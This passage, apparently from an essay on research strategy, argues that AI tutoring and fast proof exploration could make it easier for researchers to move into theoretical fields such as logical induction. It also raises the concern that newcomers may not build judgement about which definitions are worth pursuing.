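AI could also reduce the harm of a narrow intake by making it easier for researchers to change subject later. Kitcher warned that the difficulty of retraining may stop scientists from moving to the fields that need them. An interpretability researcher who wants to understand logical induction can now ask a model to explain each step and check her attempts at the exercises. If that cuts the time to learn the subject from a year to a few months, having fewer theorists now would do less harm, because the field could add more later. She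 still has to know that logical induction exists, which a course can teach her in half an hour.

Faster proofs might also help settle the disagreement about the neglected approach's chances of success. Theorists can now propose a definition, use a model to work out its consequences, and discover within days that the definition allows something absurd. Even someone who doubts the approach therefore has a reason to keep at least a few theorists working on it for now.

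The people who do this will need good judgement about definitions, and it is unclear how newcomers will acquire it. Until recently, mathematicians learned partly by working through proofs that a model can now produce in minutes. A student who skips that work may be able to get a model to prove a theorem but not know whether it was the right theorem to prove.
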